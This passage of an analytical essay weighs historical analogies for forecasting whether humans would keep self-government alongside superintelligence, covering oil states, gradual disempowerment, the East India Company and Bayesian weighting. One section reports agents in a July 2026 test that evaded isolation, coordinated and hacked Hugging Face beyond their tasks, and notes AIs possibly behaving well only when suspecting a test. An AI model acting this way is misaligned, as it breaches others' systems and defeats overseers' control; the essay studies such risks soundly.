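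Ross also tested three explanations. Oil governments might keep taxes low and buy support, they might spend more on security forces, or their economies might grow without the social changes that usually come before democracy. He found at least limited support for each. Only the first depends directly on whether a government needs its citizens' taxes, so not all of the 1.5 points can count as evidence for that mechanism.

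The main criticism is that oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. A country might have had autocratic rulers for centuries before it found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They reported that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

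Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed those data in 2014 and argued that treating the long period as a whole had obscured a change. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil in developing countries. Many governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely only after that change. Their explanation is plausible because the theory concerns governments that receive the money, but they proposed it after seeing a result that contradicted Ross's earlier one. The evidence moderately supports the claim that oil income helps autocrats stay in power, and more weakly supports the claim that it does so by freeing them from relying on taxpayers.

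Norway was a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Existing institutions can evidently survive when a government gains a large new source of income. But Norway's government continued to tax its citizens heavily and still needed them to work, so it did not become independent of them. There is no precedent yet for a democracy whose government hardly needs human labour.

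Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar pay no income tax and receive generous public services, which shows that a state can treat people well materially while giving them little power over it. Most workers in both countries are migrants, who have far fewer rights than citizens. Neither economy could run without migrant labour, but an employer can usually replace any particular worker, and the state can deport him. A forecaster who says that people will be safe as long as an AI needs them should therefore ask whether that need would give them bargaining power.

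### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the account of how organisations stay responsive to make a forecast. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state if AI steadily replaced them as workers, officials and soldiers, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI plotting to seize power.

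The argument starts with how much these systems currently rely on people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms mostly produce what people want because people have money, which they have mainly because firms need their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, that income would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI. Firms that kept employing people would lose business to firms that didn't.

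In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before machines can do everything. Demand for working horses followed a similar course. People could therefore grow richer for years while losing the basis of their bargaining power.

People might use the state to correct this by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would shift the problem to the state. The government would give citizens money instead of collecting it from them, so citizens would depend on the state while the state depended on AI companies. The government would lose less by ignoring voters, and automated police and soldiers would give it less reason to fear protests. Companies could also use their profits to influence the laws that were supposed to restrain them.

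"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer decide much, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can pay more for land, energy and materials. The oil states offer some support for the first forecast but hardly any for the second, since even an oil autocrat is human and needs human guards.

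The main objection is that somebody would still own or command the AIs. If each AI reliably did what its owner wanted, shareholders would vote to keep their profits and officials would keep their authority. The likely result would be a small group of people with enormous power, rather than humanity as a whole losing control. Critics add that the AIs could warn their owners if a plan would take away the owners' influence. They think humanity would lose control altogether only if the AIs disobeyed.

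A supporter can answer that competition might force owners to hand over more than they wanted to. Suppose one company requires people to approve important decisions, while its rival lets its AIs act at once. If human control shrinks the first company by 10 per cent once, it remains nine-tenths the size of its rival. If human control makes it fall behind by 5 per cent every year, after fifty years it is about 8 per cent of its rival's size (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Much of the disagreement is over which case is more realistic. The critics think an obedient AI could compete for its owner as hard as any other AI and leave people to decide only how the profits are used, so the yearly loss would be small.

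Ownership has failed to preserve power before. Kulveit and colleagues cite a writer who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost influence to industrialists. The aristocrats lost it to other people, however, so the example doesn't show that machines would replace owners.

The objection seems strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for people who own no AI companies. They would lose their say in either case, and their welfare would depend on whether the owners chose to share. Feeding everyone would be cheap in a much richer economy, and human owners might well do it, but their subjects could do little to make them.

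Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, thinks such scenarios leave out conflict and organised opposition (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss of influence lead to more, but in his view they ignore feedback in the other direction, such as workers organising when they see their jobs disappearing. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, just as depositors who believe a sound bank will fail can make it fail. The expectation of very powerful AI might therefore cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

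Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to remain passive, and history contains plenty of resistance to new machines. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they think competition between firms and between states would make coordination hard. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and timing could matter a great deal. Workers can stop the economy by striking while it needs their work, but the same strike might have no effect twenty years later if it no longer does.

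### The East India Company

The English East India Company was a corporation that conquered and ruled much of India, so it could appear in any of three reference classes. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600, giving a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, largely because one of his commanders had secretly agreed to change sides. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and by 1803 it had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

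A severe famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became the Company's governor there soon afterwards, estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, though some modern historians think the number was much lower. In 1771 the Company paid its shareholders a higher dividend. Hastings reported that it had also collected more tax that year than in 1768, before the famine, because its agents had "violently kept up" the revenue.

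The Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and asked the British government for a loan. Parliament agreed, and in return began to regulate how the Company governed. Further laws put the Company under a government board in 1784 and ended its trade in 1833. It then governed India on Britain's behalf and paid its shareholders out of Indian taxes. In 1857 most of the Indian soldiers in its Bengal army rebelled. Britain crushed the revolt and took over the Company's territory the following year.

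| If we class the Company as | The question it helps to answer | What its history suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A corporation | Can the society that creates a powerful company bring it back under control? | Parliament did, but it took 85 years from the first major law |
| A ruler | Does a government that lives on people's taxes look after them? | Not reliably, as the famine shows |
| A conqueror | Can a small force with local allies take over a large country? | Yes |

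The choice of class also changes how typical the Company looks. Britain has more than five million registered companies today and none of them governs a country, so among corporations the Company looks like a rare exception. A list of conquerors would include it and leave out nearly all other companies. Estimating how often an organisation with the Company's opportunities would have conquered territory requires a different list, of armed trading companies that reached weakly defended territory, including those that only traded.

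Grace's remark that people keep corporations under control is true of the East India Company only if "people" means the British. Parliament could amend the Company's charter, refuse it loans and abolish it. The people of Bengal, who suffered far more from its decisions, had no vote in Parliament and no shares. If a few governments and companies controlled superintelligence, most of humanity could be in a position more like Bengal's, even though humans were still in charge.

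The famine also shows a weakness in the idea that dependence protects people. The Company needed Bengal's farmers because they paid its taxes, and their deaths threatened its future income. But its officials in India usually hoped to make a fortune in a few years and go home, so they depended on the farmers for a much shorter time than the Company did. Adam Smith remarked in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that once such an official had left with his money, he would not care if an earthquake swallowed the whole country.

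The East India Company depended directly on its Indian soldiers, and they did the most to end its rule. Their revolt did not win independence, but it convinced Parliament that a company should no longer govern India. A company or state with automated forces would not depend on human soldiers who could revolt.

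## How much the choice changes the conclusion

The East India Company belongs in at least three reference classes, and each suggests a different forecast. A forecaster who averages the classes instead of choosing one still has to decide how much weight to give each, and that decision can affect the forecast more than any single piece of historical evidence.

### Four classes and three sets of weights

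Suppose the question is whether the weaker party keeps its self-government. The numbers in the table are all invented, as are the weights and probabilities in the calculations based on it.

| Class | Invented chance that the weaker party keeps self-government |
|---|---|
| Colonial contact | 0.1 |
| Domestic animals | 0 |
| Ageing parents among grown children | 0.9 |
| Citizens among corporations and states | 0.8 |

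The forecaster gives each class a weight, which is her probability that people and a superintelligence would relate to each other as the parties in that class do. The weights add up to 1. She multiplies each chance by its weight and adds the results. With equal weights, she gets

0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.45.

Someone who finds colonial contact the closest comparison might give it a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, which produces a forecast of 0.24. Someone else might give the 0.7 to corporations and states, which produces 0.66. The two agree about what happens in every class, but their forecasts differ by 42 percentage points.

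Equal weighting isn't neutral, because the result depends on which classes the forecaster uses. If she lists Spanish and Portuguese conquests as two classes, each with a chance of 0.1, the equally weighted average of the five classes is 0.38. If she keeps colonial contact as one class and leaves out domestic animals, the average is 0.6. She would have a good reason to leave them out, since the usual definitions of domestication already include the loss of self-government.

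### What one more case can do

New historical evidence usually arrives one case at a time. A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, called the rule of succession, shows how far one case should move a forecast. If an outcome occurred s times in n cases, the chance that it will occur in the next case is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every underlying rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It keeps small samples from producing extreme answers. After ten failures in ten cases, for example, it gives the next case a 1/12 chance of success, whereas the simple proportion is 0.

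Suppose a historian knows of ten colonial contacts, and the local society kept its self-government in one of them. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/12, or about 0.17, that the local society will keep it in the next contact. If she then finds an eleventh case in which the local society also kept its self-government, the probability rises to 3/13, or about 0.23. The extra case moves the answer for this class by about 6 percentage points, compared with 42 points from changing the weights.

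The new case moves the combined forecast even less. With equal weights, colonial contact counts for a quarter of that forecast, so the new case adds less than 2 points. Even if every contact discovered from then on had gone well, the class's figure could only rise from 0.17 towards 1, so the combined forecast could gain at most about 21 points.

Other numbers would change this comparison. If all four classes had chances between 0.4 and 0.5, changing the weights could move the forecast by at most 10 percentage points. A new case also matters more in a small class. If there are no earlier cases, one success raises Laplace's estimate from 0.5 to 0.67. So before spending months on the history of one class, a forecaster should check whether the chances differ enough between classes for the weights to matter more than that history.

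The class of superintelligences that have lived beside humans has no members, so the same formula gives 1/2, a figure that comes entirely from the starting assumption. Someone who gave equal probability to self-government, foreign rule and extinction would start from 1/3 instead.

### Revising the weights

Evidence about AI can also change the weights. For each class, the forecaster estimates the likelihood, which is how probable an observation would be if that class were the right guide. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies each weight by its likelihood, then divides each product by the total so that the new weights add up to 1.

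Suppose the observation is that AI agents, without being told to, band together and break into a system that belongs to somebody else.

| Class | Starting weight | Invented likelihood | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial contact | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.43 |
| Domestic animals | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| Ageing parents | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| Corporations and states | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.21 |

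Applying the new weights to the original four chances lowers the forecast from 0.45 to 0.34. The new weights depend only on the ratios between the likelihoods, so they would be the same if all four likelihoods were ten times smaller. A surprising observation is therefore not necessarily informative.

A forecaster who would lower her forecast after such an incident also has to raise it if she looks for one and finds nothing. The likelihoods of finding nothing are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, which give a forecast of 0.51. People easily forget this because a quiet year doesn't make the news.

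### What METR's report could contribute

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, they behaved much like the agents in the example. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

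Some hopes for life with superintelligence depend on separate AIs restraining one another, as Hinton's plan for rogue AI mothers does. In the report, agents that were meant to be separate divided up work and shared what they learned, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR also found that nearly all the agents using the message board during the attack took part in it. This makes it harder to assume that most AIs in a group would restrain the others.

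Which of the four classes the incident supports is less clear. A forecaster who thinks of Cortés will notice that newcomers entered somebody else's territory and took what they wanted. But the agents mainly wanted a passing score, and hundreds of workers who follow a coordinator's assignments and break rules to meet a target also resemble a badly run company. If the forecaster therefore swaps the two likelihoods, giving colonial contact 0.3 and corporations 0.6, the incident raises the forecast from 0.45 to 0.49.

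The forecaster also has to consider how she learned of the incident. Investigators study an event because something has gone wrong, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks. If companies run enough agents under enough conditions, at least one dramatic incident may be likely whichever class is the right guide. With likelihoods of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.9, the forecast falls only to 0.44. To get more from the evidence, she would need to know how often agents behave this way when they have the chance.

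The investigation concentrated on a single week in July and left out earlier incidents in training. Because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they warned that those agents were often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that most of the activity came from one unreleased model, and that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The second point matters because a plan to take power from people would normally involve deceiving them.

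Why the agents behaved this way is also unclear. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them. Until they do, it is hard to say whether a more capable successor would share those motives or whether better training would remove them. The agents were not superintelligent and had no opportunity to govern anyone, so the report can't show how a superintelligence would treat people under its control.

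People who know the evidence well may still give it a lot of weight. Another investigator, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. That may be a good reason to take precautions soon, even though it doesn't settle how likely each explanation is.

The forecast would instead rise if capable agents, given a real chance to gain by breaking into an outside system, nearly always left it alone and reported the opening to the people in charge. The evidence would be strongest if this held over thousands of runs, including some in which the agents had good reason to think nobody was watching. With invented likelihoods of 0.1 for colonial contact, 0.3 for domestic animals, 0.6 for ageing parents and 0.5 for corporations and states, the forecast would go from 0.45 to 0.63. An AI clever enough to suspect a test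 could behave well for that reason alone, so these likelihoods might need to be closer together for more capable systems.

### The case for combining models

Each of the four classes is a simple model of how a stronger party treats a weaker one. Combining several models often works better than relying on one, because their errors partly cancel. In 1907, for example, the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter, held at a livestock fair in Plymouth. The median of the 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, close to the true weight of 1,198, though many of the individual guesses were much further off.

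Arguing from a single analogy amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and every other analogy a weight of 0. Few people could defend those weights if they had to state them. Some forecasters therefore prefer to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to remind themselves that other reference classes exist.

After combining the classes, a forecaster can adjust the result for an important fact that none of them includes, such as people's ability to examine an AI before releasing it. She has to avoid counting that fact twice. If she gave colonial contact a low weight because the Aztecs did not create Cortés the way people create AI, she has already partly accounted for it.

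Averaging poor analogies helps only if their errors partly cancel out. Galton's competitors had all seen the ox, and some guessed too high while others guessed too low. The analogies for superintelligence may all err in the same direction, because the stronger party in all four classes is either human or an organisation of humans. Grown children share their parents' human nature, and a state needs officials who can refuse orders. If those facts explain why the weaker party sometimes keeps its self-government, and neither holds for a superintelligent AI, then every favourable figure could be too high, and averaging would not correct this.

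The objection is a convincing reason not to add weak analogies for the sake of balance. An analogy that fails the relevance test should get little or no weight, however popular it is. But the objection does not justify relying on one poor analogy, since the resulting forecast has the same faults and no chance of errors cancelling.

The calculation with Bayes' rule also assumes that exactly one class is the right guide. In 2011 the computer scientist Kristine Monteith and her colleagues found that this assumption can make standard Bayesian averaging of prediction programs perform worse than simpler ways of combining them. As evidence builds up, the method puts nearly all the weight on the best program, even when a mixture would predict better.

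People might also face both a risk that a superintelligence seizes power by force, as in colonial contact, and a risk that they slowly lose influence over institutions that no longer depend on them. Suppose they have a 0.1 chance of keeping self-government through the first danger and a 0.8 chance of keeping it through the second. The average is 0.45, but if the dangers are independent and people have to get through both, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. So a forecaster can average the probabilities if her classes describe alternative futures, but has to multiply them if the classes describe separate dangers within one future.

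### When to report a range

A single number is useful when someone has to place a bet or compare many risks, and when informed people would choose similar weights. For superintelligence, informed people often choose very different weights. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned specialists still differed more than a hundredfold after eight weeks of discussion. A number halfway between those estimates would represent neither group's opinion.

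If reasonable weights give forecasts from 0.24 to 0.66, reporting both figures with the weights that produce them is more informative than reporting a single figure. Readers can then see what they would have to believe to accept either one. The range shows only how far the forecast moves under the weights that the forecaster considered. It is not a margin of error, and nobody has shown that the true chance has, say, a 90 per cent probability of lying inside it.

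The range should usually be wider than that, because all four classes could be misleading. Suppose the forecaster puts a weight of 0.4 on "none of these" and divides the other 0.6 equally among the four. The classes then contribute 0.27 to her forecast. She has no estimate of the chance if none of them applies, so the remaining weight could add anything from 0 to 0.4, and her forecast runs from 0.27 to 0.67. Assuming a chance of 0.5 in that case would give a single forecast of 0.47, but she would have no basis for the 0.5.

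Sometimes a wide range of forecasts is enough to make a decision. Suppose a government would pay for a safeguard if the chance of losing self-government were above 10 per cent. Forecasts of 0.24 and 0.66 for keeping self-government put the chance of losing it at 76 and 34 per cent, so the government should pay in either case. If the safeguard were worth its price only above 50 per cent, the two forecasts would lead to opposite decisions, and it would be worth working hard on the weights.

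### How comparisons sway people directly

A vivid comparison may also influence people who never think about weights. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported experiments in which people read about rising crime in an invented city, described as either a beast or a virus. Most people in both groups favoured enforcement, such as more policing, but the beast group did so more often. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the text, which suggests that the metaphor works by affecting how people interpret what they read next.

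*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports further experiments in which very few people thought the metaphor played an important part in their decision. People who couldn't remember the metaphor were affected as much as those who could. Republicans chose enforcement more often than other people and were less swayed by the metaphor.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four later experiments that did not find the effect, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The researchers added a version of the text that called crime simply a "problem", and other versions without supporting phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could suit either a beast or a virus. In two experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before they read the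 text. People became keener on enforcement after reading about crime, whichever word the text used. The first three experiments had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers made the fourth large enough to detect one.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people had come to see one of the possible answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. People used to see the programmes as a form of enforcement, rating them 59 on a scale from 0 (pure social reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but by 2014 the average rating was 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the programmes as reform, they found an effect of the metaphor after all in the data from the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues.

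Reclassifying an answer after a failed replication is not a strong defence by itself, because it gives researchers a second chance to get the result they want. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment that offered only two answers, street patrols and education reform. Among the 521 people in the analysis, the metaphor again affected which answer they chose.

The effect is probably real but modest. In the 2013 experiments with five possible answers, its size was 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale where researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. If people were evenly split between enforcement and reform overall, an effect of 0.15 would mean that about 57 per cent of one group and 43 per cent of the other chose enforcement. That could decide a close vote, but most people would give the same answer with either metaphor.

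These experiments were about crime, and each person saw only one metaphor. Someone who hears both the Aztec argument and the dog argument may react differently. Results from different studies are also hard to combine because researchers define metaphors and frames inconsistently, as Stone (2026) complains in *Narrative Frames*. Still, people may not notice how a comparison influences them, so it seems wise for a forecaster to write down the weight she gives each analogy before reading a dramatic account of one case, and to give a reason for any later change.

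#### How Americans describe AI

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like". They gathered about 11,800 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were to tools and brains, at about 10 per cent each, followed by search engines at 9 per cent. About 4 per cent compared AI to a child and 2 per cent to an animal. No group consisted of conquerors, parents or corporations, so the comparisons most common in arguments about superintelligence are not the ones most people use. However, the question was about how AI works, and people might answer differently if asked how a superintelligence would treat them.

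People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and the few who called it a thief trusted it less. Demographic differences and how often people used AI accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to about 15 per cent, and then adding how warm, competent and human-like each person's metaphor made AI sound raised it to 21 per cent.

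The survey can't show that the metaphors caused the trust. Someone who already trusts AI may choose a friendly comparison, and a painter who has lost work to it may choose "thief". Cheng and colleagues say that their data do not support conclusions about cause. Researchers would have to assign metaphors for AI at random to establish cause, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did for crime.

#### Two comparisons that affected law and policy

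Comparisons can have larger effects once officials or judges adopt them. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI, including as an animal, a slave, a weapon, humanity's "mind children" and the next stage of evolution. He thinks each draws attention to some problems and hides others. Instead of looking for the correct one, he recommends asking which others someone could have chosen and what each would imply for regulation.

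For over a decade, the American military described computer networks as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this expanded the military's role in protecting networks and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* says more cautiously that the term "helped justify" these changes. The caution seems right, because the military also had practical reasons. In 2008 malicious software spread through its networks, including classified ones, and officials might well have set up a new command whatever term they used.

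The other example is from the mid-2000s, when American courts hearing complaints of censorship by search companies tended to compare search results to newspaper editorials. The American constitution gives editors strong protection when they decide what to print, so the comparison favoured the companies. In 2007, for instance, a federal court in Delaware relied partly on a case about a newspaper when it rejected a man's demand that Google and other companies carry his political advertisements. If the court had compared a search engine to a telephone company, which generally has to serve everyone, the man would have had a better argument.
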